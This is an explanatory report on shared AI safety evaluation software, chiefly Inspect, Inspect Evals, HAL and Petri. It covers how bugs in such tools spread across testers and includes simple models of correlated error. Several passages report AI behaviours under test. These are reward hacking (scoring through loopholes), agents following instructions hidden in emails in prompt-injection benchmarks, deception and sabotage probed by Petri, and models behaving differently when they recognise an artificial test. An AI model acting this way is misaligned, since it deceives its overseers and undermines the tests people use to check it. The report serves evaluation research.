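# Shared evaluation tools in AI safety testing, and how their errors are found and corrected

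## What a safety test is made of, and which parts are shared

AI safety testing measures the abilities and behaviours of an AI model that could cause harm. Much of it is automatic. Software gives the model questions or tasks and collects the answers, and a program or a second model marks them. Developers report test scores and safety findings in documents called system cards. They also compare the results with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. Government institutes also run tests and publish reports on them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, observe that scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment despite the known limits of what they measure. Buyers use the scores too, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the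 January 2026 notice with which NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft guide to such tests.

Few testers build all of this themselves. Most use questions someone else wrote, run them in software someone else maintains, and download the files from a third party's servers. Sharing these parts saves a lot of work and makes results easier to compare, but a mistake in one part can affect everyone who relies on it. The effects depend on which part contains the mistake.

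A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. An evaluation framework, or harness, is the software that presents the tasks to a model, runs its actions, scores the result and keeps a log. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 57 harnesses, calls the benchmark the "what" of a test and the harness the "how". An implementation is a coded version of a benchmark inside a framework, with its own prompts, settings and scoring code, and a popular benchmark may have several. Inspect, a free framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, is a good source of examples because the institute publishes a running list of the faults it fixes.

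### A little vocabulary from software

A repository stores a project's files and the history of every change to them, usually on a public site such as GitHub. A commit is one saved change, identified by a short code. An issue is a fault report or request filed publicly on the project's tracking page. A pull request is a proposed change to the files, which the maintainers review before accepting it. A version number labels a release, so two people who install "0.3.284" get the same code. For example, the Inspect 0.3.284 section of UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix to how files reach the test environment from Windows machines. The fix has the commit code 39f0b44 and closes issue 5786.

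*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends giving each test a three-part version number. The first part changes when the test's design changes significantly, the second when something is added or adjusted, and the third when a bug is fixed. The guide also advises testers to record the commit, the model version and the settings with their logs, because the logs may be impossible to interpret later without them.

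### One exam question and one hacking task

Suppose a tester wants to run one question from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and one task from Cybench, a set of professional-level challenges from hacking competitions. Inspect Evals' *WMDP* describes the first benchmark as 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. (Inspect Evals is a public repository of benchmarks coded for Inspect.) Say the WMDP question has four options and C is correct. In the Cybench task, the model has to break into something and retrieve a secret string of text, the "flag".

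The run begins with the task data. If the answer key says B when the right answer is C, the run finishes without an error and a model that correctly answers C loses a point. The software can also introduce errors when the key is correct. Until version 0.3.287, Inspect accepted questions with a blank option, which could shift the letters of the other options, so the letter in the key might not match the one the model saw. For the hacking task, the worst case is a challenge that is impossible to solve because a file is missing or a server is set up wrongly. Every model fails it, so the task looks hard. UK AISI built its cyber-testing tool partly to encourage researchers to check that each task has a solution.

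The next part is the prompt, which is the text around the question, including instructions for answering it. Small differences in the prompt can change a model's score without producing an error message. Zhao and colleagues cite users who got different scores for the same model on MMLU, a well-known general-knowledge benchmark, from two frameworks with different prompt templates and scoring logic. Someone who had only one of those scores would have seen nothing wrong with it.

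The software then has to reach the model, on a developer's servers or on the tester's own machines. An outage at this point is obvious, but a request that goes to the wrong model is much harder to notice, because the answers would still be fluent and plausible. This could happen in Inspect until version 0.3.277 (6 October 2026). If a tester ran several models at once through Hugging Face's software, concurrent requests could all go to the first request's model, with the first request's settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of a related problem, in which a provider serves a model in a degraded state, perhaps with its internal numbers stored at lower precision. This is hard to spot in overall results. Differences in serving software can also have a large effect on scores. Zhao and colleagues report a case in LM Eval, another widely used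 framework, where the open model Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on the quiz benchmark TriviaQA through one piece of serving software and 0.070 through another. A tester who saw only the second score might well conclude that the model was bad at answering trivia questions.

The model answers the WMDP question in a single reply, but the Cybench task takes several steps and depends on a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it keep acting. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the loop continues until the model submits a flag or hits a limit. If a tool is faulty, the resulting failures look much like those of an incompetent model. UK AISI fixed one tool that typed the word "None" into the command line when the model pressed enter without any text, and another whose "back" and "forward" mouse clicks always failed. Kirgis and colleagues collected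 evaluations in which tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. Some of those errors were surely the models' own, but no one can tell which from the pass rate alone.

The commands run in a sandbox, a computer environment isolated from everything else. The sandbox in Inspect Evals' implementation of *CyberGym*, another hacking benchmark, has four containers: one for the model to work in, one with the vulnerable program, one with the repaired program, and one that passes submissions between them. A container that fails to start usually raises an error, but one that starts in the wrong state may not. If somebody has left the solution in it, the model can pass without any hacking, and if it lacks something the task needs, the model fails whatever it does. Dropping tasks that the sandbox can't support avoids the second problem. Inspect Evals' implementation of *InterCode*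 leaves out 22 of the benchmark's 100 challenges because they need internet access.

The scorer decides whether an answer passes, and its mistakes are perhaps the hardest to notice, because its output is what people look at. Before version 0.3.264, of 16 September 2026, Inspect's multiple-choice code could mark a correct answer of C to the earlier WMDP question wrong if the model put the letter in bold, because the code did not recognise letters inside bold markers, brackets or mathematical notation. This fault would take points throughout the test from a model that habitually writes in bold but none from one that writes plain letters, so it could change the models' order as well as their scores.

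Scorers also err by giving too much credit. Another Inspect bug, fixed in version 0.3.277, gave full marks whenever the reference answer was empty after the software stripped it for comparison. *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) describes a 3,700-line harness that its authors built to compare AI agents on research tasks. Two halves of the harness, written in different programming languages, assigned different meanings to the same result, so the harness silently recorded every failed script as a success.

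The log keeps the trajectory, the record of what the model said and did. A fault in the log may do harm even if it doesn't change the score, because testers use the log to find other faults. Before version 0.3.286, Inspect could read a truncated log as an empty one without raising an error. The same release also fixed a flaw that could leave an agent's commands out of the transcript.

The last part of a test is the summary score. For WMDP, this is the share of correct answers, and it depends on whether questions the model never answered are counted. That choice can appreciably change the result of a biosecurity test. When OpenAI's systems blocked a prompt as a biological risk, Inspect used to treat the question as a failed run; since version 0.3.274, it records that a content filter stopped the reply. For hacking tasks, the number of attempts matters more. In the Google DeepMind challenges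 that Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* reproduces, a model gets ten attempts at each task and passes if one succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of a pass is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. A model with p = 0.1 passes 65% of the time with ten attempts but 41% with five, and changing the number of attempts takes one command-line option.

### What counts as an error

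An error is a failure of the test to do what its developers intended, such as a wrong answer key or a scorer that rejects answers in bold type. A test can also work exactly as intended and measure the wrong thing. The WMDP paper calls its benchmark a proxy, and one may reasonably doubt whether a model that answers such questions could help anybody build a weapon. Correcting the code would not settle that doubt, because it concerns what the benchmark can show. Zhao and colleagues treat the two problems as independent, since a sound measure gives unreliable numbers when the software is fragile, and reliable software can run a poor measure flawlessly. The shared errors discussed in this report are errors in software and answer keys.

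Whether a test setting distorts the result or is part of the design depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure, which its developers do not always write down. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a limit on how much text a hacking agent may produce. A limit that stops the agent early distorts the result if the benchmark is meant to measure general ability at cyberattacks, but it is part of the design if the benchmark is meant to measure only one model with one scaffold and one budget.

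Testers also have to distinguish errors in the test from real failures by the model, and they need a rule for this before they see the scores. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a project that runs many agent benchmarks through common software, has a usable rule. It reruns a task when the sandbox did not start, when the scorer crashed because an outside file was missing, or when a judging model returned unusable output because its own connection had failed. It keeps the result, without a rerun, when the agent ran out of time, refused the task on policy grounds, or filled up its memory because of how it worked.

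### A name, a piece of code, a supplier

Testers can share a benchmark, an implementation of it, a supplier, or a host. People tend to call all of these "using the same test", but the errors that spread between testers are different in each case.

A common benchmark spreads errors in its questions and answer key to every test that uses the same questions, but tests that name the same benchmark may use different ones. The implementation described in Inspect Evals' *Cybench* runs 39 of the benchmark's 40 tasks, leaving one out because of its software licence, while an older copy of the page has all 40. A model that solves 20 tasks would score 51.3% on the 39-task version and 50% on the 40-task version. The WMDP dataset has 4,157 questions in the Center for AI Safety's announcement page, *The WMDP Benchmark*, and 3,668 in the published paper, *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Two system cards could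 therefore both report WMDP results but use sets that differ by nearly 500 questions.

Tests that run on the same code share its errors, even if they use different benchmarks. A biology test and a law test run through the same multiple-choice scorer share the bold-type fault, but two groups that run WMDP in different frameworks do not, even though their questions are the same. Code can also be right for one dataset and wrong for another. LM Eval's version of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, relied on the answers meaning "unknown" always being at fixed positions in a list. Zhao and colleagues report that it silently misclassified over 8,000 answers on a dataset with a different arrangement.

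Tests can share a supplier or host even if their questions and scoring code differ. A supplier may write tasks or run test environments for several developers. A host stores the files. CyberGym's 236 gigabytes of data come from Hugging Face unless the tester already has a copy, and the Google DeepMind challenges download ready-made containers, with the flags inside, from a remote store. When a host removes a file, the runs that need it break and people notice. If a host or supplier quietly changes a file, every later run uses the changed version, even though the tester's own code is the same.

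Sharing tools still makes sense. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends common frameworks because they reduce the errors each group would make writing its own code. But Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), who maintain Inspect Evals, warn in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* that repositories like theirs could become "single points of failure" and spread a mistake across the whole research community. They check new implementations by running leading models on part of the data and investigating any result more than 5% away from the original authors' figure. Contributors often test only 10 to 20% of a benchmark, or as much as $100 will buy, so they can miss rare faults. Abbas and her co-authors also found that the original code sometimes has bugs, and a copy that reproduces a bug will pass the check.

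## How a few open-source frameworks came into common use

For years, organisations that tested language models mostly wrote their own testing code and did not share it. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire (2024) blames this practice for duplicated work, a lack of peer review and fewer tests than everybody wanted. A few open-source frameworks have since replaced much of this private code. The main sources for this history are release notes, funding applications and organisations' statements about the software they use.

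### From EleutherAI's harness to Inspect

In 2021 EleutherAI, a research collective that trained open alternatives to OpenAI's GPT-3, first released its Language Model Evaluation Harness, which section 1 called LM Eval. The harness ran a model on many existing benchmarks through one interface, so developers could compare a new open model with older ones without coding each benchmark again. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, chose the harness to run its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Anyone who submitted a model to the leaderboard then got a score from EleutherAI's code, even if they had never installed it.

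LM Eval was built around questions with short answers. Testing whether a model can break into a server also requires tools, a sandbox and a record of many steps. UK AISI released Inspect in May 2024 with this kind of test in mind. JJ Allaire developed it during a sabbatical at the institute, according to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025). Allaire had earlier founded RStudio, a company known for data-analysis software, so he had experience building tools that many researchers use.

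Inspect supplied the software but few ready-made tests. On 13 November 2024, UK AISI announced Inspect Evals, the public repository of benchmarks described in section 1, which it had built with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute. UK AISI's engineers led the work on Inspect, while Arcadia Impact manages Inspect Evals under a contract with UK AISI. Figures from Allaire, Abbas and colleagues, Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals* and UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* show that both projects grew quickly.

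| Date | Tests in Inspect Evals | Contributors to Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "dozens" | over 50 |
| July 2025 | 70+ | no figure |
| September 2025 | 90+ | no figure |
| June 2026 | 200+ | 240+ |

### Why one user attracts the next

The most obvious reason to adopt a shared framework is that it saves the work of building one. If ten organisations each code the same twenty benchmarks, they write 200 implementations, but if they share, they write only twenty. Sharing saves more work on tests in which a model acts over many steps, because these also need somewhere safe to run untrusted code and a way to manage calls to the companies that serve the models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own framework. In a statement that UK AISI published, Apollo cited "features which would take us months to build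 ourselves", mainly secure sandboxes and tools for examining what a model is doing. Apollo now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect.

Maintaining a framework may take more work than writing it. UK AISI put out eleven releases of Inspect between 6 and 31 October 2026, adding support for new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and repairing connections that broke when Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity changed their software. A group with a private framework would have had to make equivalent repairs itself, or do without the affected models until it did.

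Testers who want a fair comparison with other models' published scores also have a reason to use the implementation others have used, since prompts and scorers affect results. The maintainers, in turn, have a reason to add benchmarks that are already popular. Abbas and colleagues favour additions to Inspect Evals that have research citations, come from a major lab or academic group, and have existing results to compare against. Allaire reports that the first release included most of the benchmarks that leading developers commonly report. Developers' reports therefore influence what goes into the repository, and the repository makes those benchmarks the easiest for the next tester to run. Abbas and her co-authors also work against this pattern by giving priority to abilities that few of their existing tests cover.

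Users also contribute to Inspect. Arcadia Impact organises volunteer engineers into groups of five to ten, each with a technical project manager, that spend five weeks turning published papers into working Inspect tests. Others write add-ons. UK AISI lists sandboxes for several kinds of cloud computing, some written by its own staff and others by outsiders, as well as Docent, a tool from the research group Transluce for searching and summarising logs. Each addition gives other organisations another reason to choose Inspect, and some of them then contribute their own.

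This growth can make it harder to know which test somebody ran. UK AISI's *Evals*, a catalogue of tests that run in Inspect, has entries from both Inspect Evals and Harbor, a project for running agent benchmarks (see section 1), so some benchmarks appear twice. Frontier-CS, a set of computer-science problems, has 238 tasks in one entry and 172 in the other, which leaves out the research problems. SWE-bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark, has the same 731 tasks in both entries, but one entry hides the code's history and blocks access to GitHub so that models can't look up the answers.

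Official backing probably helped too. UK AISI, a government institute, pays for Inspect's development and uses the software itself, which should reassure outside groups that it will be maintained. The institute says that other government institutions have adopted Inspect and its sandboxing tools. In 2026 it also published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of its testing setup, including how it isolates dangerous tests, routes calls to model providers and hosts large models. Organisations that follow the guide will share these practices as well as the framework.

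Nobody has measured how much each of these reasons contributed. Most of the explanations come from people who run the projects, and Apollo's is the only account here of an organisation comparing Inspect with what it already had.

### Who relies on Inspect

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, uses Inspect for its evaluations. Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of its technical staff, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to them in a comment published by UK AISI. METR has also built its own platform on top of Inspect for running tests in the cloud, and it contributes improvements back. UK AISI says that Inspect powers "many" of its own tests of leading models, without saying how many use something else.

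Inspect Evals has similar users. In a funding application of September 2025, Arcadia Impact named UK AISI, METR, the research institute RAND, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Michael Schmatz of UK AISI wrote in the same application that CAISI based its version of Cybench on the public one in Inspect Evals. An error in the public version could therefore have reached the UK and US governments' hacking tests, unless CAISI found it while adapting the code.

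These overlaps matter most when a developer presents several outside testers as independent checks on a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside participants in one developer's safety testing: SecureBio, Pattern Labs, METR, Apollo Research, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, CAISI, UK AISI and Microsoft's red team. At least four of them have a documented connection to Inspect or Inspect Evals.

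| Outside tester | What it tested for this developer | Connection to the shared software |
|---|---|---|
| METR | automation of AI research, rogue replication, sabotage | runs its evaluations on a platform built on Inspect |
| Apollo Research | covert and deceptive actions | builds all new evaluations on Inspect |
| UK AISI | cyber, biological and chemical abilities; safeguards | created Inspect and uses it for many tests |
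| CAISI | cyber, biological and chemical abilities; safeguards | based its Cybench implementation on Inspect Evals |

Four organisations with different staff and questions can still make largely independent judgements, even if they run the same software. METR and Apollo, for example, use different tasks. But a fault in how Inspect runs a tool or reads an answer could affect several organisations' results at once, making agreement between those results weaker evidence than it seemed.

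The table doesn't establish that the four used Inspect for those particular tests, or which version they had, so it can't show that a fault of this kind affected that developer's results. Adoption records in general give little detail about how a tool was used. A download may be an automatic installation on a machine that never tests anything, and a GitHub star takes one click. People who do use a tool may never base a safety decision on its results. Arcadia Impact found that people use Inspect Evals for testing before a model's release, but also to try out new scaffolds, study whether models know they are being tested, and follow trends. Its supporting statements come from users it asked for help with a funding application, so they are likely to be favourable.

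Two of the uses on Arcadia's list produce scores that need not appear in a public report, so a count of published scores would miss them. Testers run Inspect Evals benchmarks before an exercise to confirm that they have set up a new model correctly, and during the exercise to check whether an unusual result makes sense. A faulty benchmark could lead a tester to accept a badly configured model or explain away a correct result.

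### HAL and Petri

Inspect lets each organisation run its own tests, whereas the Princeton University group that built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs the tests itself. The group tests AI agents through one harness on many machines at once and publishes the costs beside the scores. Its first large study covered nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 a run. Readers can use the results without paying for the runs, but any mistake in the harness can affect those results. The group publishes its logs, which outsiders can check for such mistakes.

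Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 as a free tool for finding bad tendencies in models, such as deception, flattery and willingness to help with harmful requests. An "auditor" model simulates a situation and talks to the model under test, and a "judge" model then reads the transcript and scores it for misbehaviour. Petri has no fixed answer key, so its results depend on how the auditor behaves and how the judge scores misbehaviour. Two testers who use Petri with the same auditor and judge share those models' blind spots as well as the code.

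Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research, so a government body was testing a developer's model partly with a tool that a developer had built. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, so that people inside and outside the industry would see its results as neutral and credible.

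The transfer removes one conflict of interest, since Anthropic no longer controls changes to a tool that outsiders use to judge its models. Any assumptions that Anthropic's researchers built into the original remain. The third version, released with the transfer, lets users adjust the auditor and the model under test separately, which may help testers find some of those assumptions. An add-on called Dish runs the tests with a model's real instructions and scaffold, because a model that recognises an artificial test may behave differently.

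Meridian Labs now contributes to much of the shared software. One of its founders, Allaire, created Inspect. The organisation also makes Scout, which analyses Inspect's logs, Viz, which displays them, one of the cloud sandboxes, and the connection that brings Harbor's tasks into Inspect. A tester could run an agent in Inspect, in Meridian's sandbox, and then use Scout to search the logs for problems. The tools work well together because the same people make them, but this also means that a mistaken assumption in one could easily appear in another, including the tool meant to catch it.

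### Many benchmarks and little agreement

Concern about depending on a few test sets predates all of these tools. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Bernard Koch and colleagues studied which datasets machine-learning researchers used in their papers. They found that work on a given task was concentrating on fewer datasets over time, and that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use. Their count covers machine learning in general and ends before the current safety tests appeared, so it doesn't measure safety testing today.

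A newer count, in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), found two benchmarks for the safety of AI agents in 2023 and 40 by early 2026. It left out tests of pure ability, such as SWE-bench, and tests of what chatbots say, such as BBQ. Li and colleagues didn't count how many of the 40 were in regular use, so common use could still be limited to a few.

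The 40 benchmarks are also less varied than their number suggests. Thirty-four use a sandbox with simulated surroundings, and only five use full containers or live systems. Twenty-eight score the agent with fixed rules. Twenty-four report safety without reporting whether the agent could do anything useful, so an agent that fails at everything may look safe. None focuses mainly on robustness, such as whether an agent behaves the same way when somebody rewords the request. If a group runs three of these benchmarks as a cross-check, all three may have the same gap.

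Some benchmarks also share authors. Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field* lists five well-known benchmarks as the company's research: MMLU, WMDP, Cybench, HarmBench and AgentHarm. MMLU is older than the company, so the list evidently includes earlier work by its people. Gray Swan is also one of the nine outside testers in the Future of Life Institute's list. Shared authorship doesn't mean these benchmarks have the same errors, but it does mean they reflect a less diverse set of opinions about what to test than five separate names would suggest.

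Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks to see how far the benchmarks agree. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks it is given. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal limits to meet a target. The table gives the rate of unsafe behaviour for five of the models, so lower is better.

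| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok 4.20 is the least safe of the twelve on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues summarise the agreement with Kendall's W, which compares several rankings of the same things. For m benchmarks and n models, one adds up each model's ranks, takes S, the sum of the squared differences between those totals and their average, and calculates

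W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

with a correction for ties. W is 1 if every benchmark puts the models in the same order and 0 if every model ends up with the same total. Four unrelated rankings give 0.25 on average. Li and colleagues got 0.10 for the eleven models with complete results (p = 0.94), and they conclude that there is no evidence of agreement.

There are two reasons not to read too much into this. The benchmarks cover three different risks, and a model may well refuse harmful jobs but follow hidden instructions. Some of the rankings are also mostly noise. AgentHarm used 50 tasks, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 differ by only one of them, two against three. On InjecAgent, ten of the eleven models tied at zero.

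On AgentDojo, every attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none did on InjecAgent, which tests the same risk. Li and colleagues take these attack rates of 1.00 as evidence of a real weakness, that capable models follow any instruction they see. As support, they show that four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces rank the models in much the same order. However, they calculate the attack rate as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score. If that score already counted successful attacks, the subtraction would reverse the results in every workplace, so the rankings would still match despite the mistake.

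Recalculating W from the published, rounded rates, with tied models sharing a rank, gives 0.19, which is higher than the published figure but still no sign of agreement. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises W to 0.56, a value that unrelated rankings would reach only about 1% of the time. Grok would then be the least safe of the eleven models on all four benchmarks. That the column is reversed is a conjecture based on odd-looking numbers, and the result files Li and colleagues released should be enough to settle it. Until somebody checks them, the finding that safety benchmarks disagree depends heavily on the AgentDojo column.

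In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which gathers scores from 17 benchmarks in one place, according to iAfrica, a news site drawing on TechCrunch's reporting. One benchmark measures reward hacking, or getting a good score through a loophole without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon had the best result on prompt injection, failing within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst, at 94.3%.

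Most public figures on model safety come from the developers themselves, so outside results are welcome. But here one company, Gray Swan, chooses the tests, runs them and publishes the results. It developed some of the field's best-known benchmarks and also sells protection for AI systems. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It is releasing another 12 benchmarks that it developed with Nvidia, whose own model did badly on prompt injection. That result is some evidence of Gray Swan's independence, though a reader would still want to know how the two companies divided the work on the new tests.

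### Hosts, packages and funders

A free framework still depends on services that its maintainers don't control, the most important of which is Hugging Face. Many Inspect tests fetch their questions from Hugging Face's servers, and Inspect can load a whole test definition, including its settings, from there.

Inspect and Inspect Evals also depend on ordinary software packages. Both are Python packages, and installing them brings in many others from public registries. Arcadia Impact reports that some evaluations stopped working when a Hugging Face package moved to version 4.0.0. It also warns that a changed package can make a test behave differently without anyone noticing. The October 2026 releases of Inspect fixed several outright failures caused by package changes. Version 0.3.283, for example, fixed a crash with version 2.0 of Anthropic's package.

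Inspect Evals has surprisingly little funding. UK AISI pays for its upkeep, and Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, supported the organising of volunteers. For September to November 2025, Arcadia Impact expected £53,000 from its contract with the institute, or less than £18,000 a month for a repository that two governments used. It had asked to double its staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people to 3, but budget limits and a new requirement to include value-added tax left it with 1.2. It estimated that this was about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer at least 80% of fault reports and proposed changes on schedule.

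Arcadia therefore asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a site where donors fund small projects, and warned that most reviews and repairs might stop without it. It raised the full amount, including $10,000 that Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, gave from funds he distributes for others, and a final $20,000 from the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda. Both thought a larger funder should take over. These figures are from 2025, and the repository has more than doubled in size since, so they are a poor guide to its current budget.

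The same few sources support other shared tools. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, also funds the Princeton group behind HAL, as do Schmidt Sciences and the university. OpenAI and Google gave the group free use of their models, which it needs because running agents is expensive. One of Arcadia's engineers was working for Anthropic as a contractor while he maintained Inspect Evals. Arrangements like these are hard to avoid in a small field, and none shows that anyone distorted a result. But they mean that a budget cut at one institute or foundation could slow repairs to tests that many others use, including organisations that have never paid for them.

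## What theory says about errors that many testers share

How much four testers' agreement should increase readers' trust in a result depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a test misses a dangerous ability one time in five. If the four testers' errors are independent, all four will miss it 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). If every miss comes from a fault in software they share, all four will miss it 20% of the time, as often as one tester would alone.

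Two simple models, made for this report with invented numbers, illustrate what testers lose and save by sharing evaluation tools. They show how the quantities are related, but not how large the errors in real tests are.

### Ten testers with one tool

Suppose k groups measure the same model. Each group reports the true score plus two errors, one from the shared tool and one of its own. The shared error is the same for everybody and has a standard deviation (its typical size) of s. The groups' own errors have a standard deviation of e. Assume that all these errors average zero and are independent of each other. The variance of the groups' average, which is the square of its typical error, is then

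s² + e²/k.

Adding groups shrinks the second term but does not change the first. With s = 5 points and e = 3, one group's result is typically off by √34, or 5.8 points, and the average of ten groups is off by √25.9, or 5.1. If the ten groups had written separate tools with independent errors, both terms would shrink, and the average would be off by only 1.8 points. In this example, averaging ten groups that share a tool is about as accurate as averaging 1.3 independent groups, and averaging a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than 1.4.

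The groups could not see this in their results, which would differ only because of each group's own errors. The scores would scatter by about 3 points, so the usual formula (3/√10) would give a typical error of 0.9 points for the average, when the real figure is 5.1.

If five groups use the first tool and five use a second, the typical error of the overall average falls to 3.7 points. More usefully, the two tools' averages will typically differ by about 7 points, and because the groups' own errors would produce a gap of only about 2, somebody would probably look for the cause.

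The same model also gives a reason to share tools. Many readers mainly want to know which of two AI models scores higher. If one group tests the first and another group tests the second, a shared error that moves both scores equally cancels out of the comparison. The typical error in the difference is then 4.2 points, compared with 8.2 with separate tools. But some errors don't cancel, such as the bold-type fault described in section 1, which took points only from models that write their answers in bold. Cancelling also doesn't help a developer who compares one score with a fixed capability threshold.

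### Many users looking for one fault

The first model treated the shared error as fixed. The second allows for people finding and repairing faults, and a popular tool has more people who might find one. In this model, a tool has n users, and each independently finds a given fault at a rate of p per year. The first to find it reports it, and the repair reaches everyone at once.

If each of a shared tool's n users finds a fault at a rate of p per year, the fault lasts 1/(np) years on average. It affects all n users for that time, so the total exposure is 1/p user-years, however many users there are. If the n users instead have private tools with one fault each, each user takes 1/p years on average to find the fault, and the total is n/p user-years.

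If p = 0.1, a user working alone would need ten years on average to find a fault. With 50 users, a shared fault lasts about ten weeks and causes 10 user-years of exposure, whereas fifty private faults cause 500. This fifty-fold reduction is the best argument for sharing.

The advantage of sharing, however, depends on users continuing to check. Someone who adopts a tool that two governments already use may reasonably assume that others have looked for mistakes. If everyone reasons this way, and p falls in proportion to 1/n, the shared fault lasts ten years and causes 500 user-years of error. Sharing then has no advantage, and all fifty users are wrong at the same time. If p falls only in proportion to 1/√n, the total is about 71 user-years, so sharing can still be worthwhile when each user checks much less.

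Some of the model's other assumptions also favour sharing. One is that the shared tool has only one fault, although a tool that serves many users may be more complicated than a private one. Another is that a repair reaches everyone, although some users stay on old versions and published scores don't update automatically. A third is that fifty users being wrong together is no worse than fifty being wrong at different times, although in the second case some of them could correct the others.

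The rate p also differs greatly between faults. The first user to hit a crash will usually notice it, but a fault that produces a believable wrong number may go unnoticed for years. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found faults of the second kind in HAL, the Princeton leaderboard described in section 2, although its builders had intended the common harness to remove bugs. Liu observes that people rarely recompute what such code has done once a leaderboard is public. For these faults p may be close to zero, so even a large number of users doesn't help much. Liu could find them only because HAL publishes its records, and an outsider would have had little chance of finding the same mistakes in a private tool.

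### Do separately written programs fail independently?

The figure of 1.8 points for ten separate tools depends on the assumption that their errors are unrelated. Engineers once relied on the same assumption for safety-critical software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a wrong majority should be extremely rare.

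John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986. They asked students at two universities to write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. Twenty-seven programs entered, nine from the University of Virginia and eighteen from the University of California, Irvine. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million random tests and compared each program's 241 outputs per test with those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

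Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. To see whether the failures were independent, Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate pᵢ to calculate how often programs would fail together if they were. Under independence, the chance that no program fails on a given test, P₀, is the product of the 27 values of (1 − pᵢ). They calculated P₁, the chance that exactly one fails, in a similar way. Two or more programs should then fail together on a share 1 − P₀ − P₁ of the tests, or about 126 in a million. They did so on 1,255 in a million, about ten times as many. In two of those tests, eight programs failed together.

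About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults occurred across both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. Other programmers handled only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a line. Two programs with this mistake failed 231 and 37 times. It would be hard to tell from those counts that the failures had a common cause, but every time the program with 37 failures failed, the other did too.

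Knight and Leveson conclude that separate versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. They tested only one problem, with programs of at most 1,004 lines, mostly written by people with little professional experience, though the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several shared faults. Some supporters of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently. AI tests need far less reliability than that, so a weaker kind of independence may be enough.

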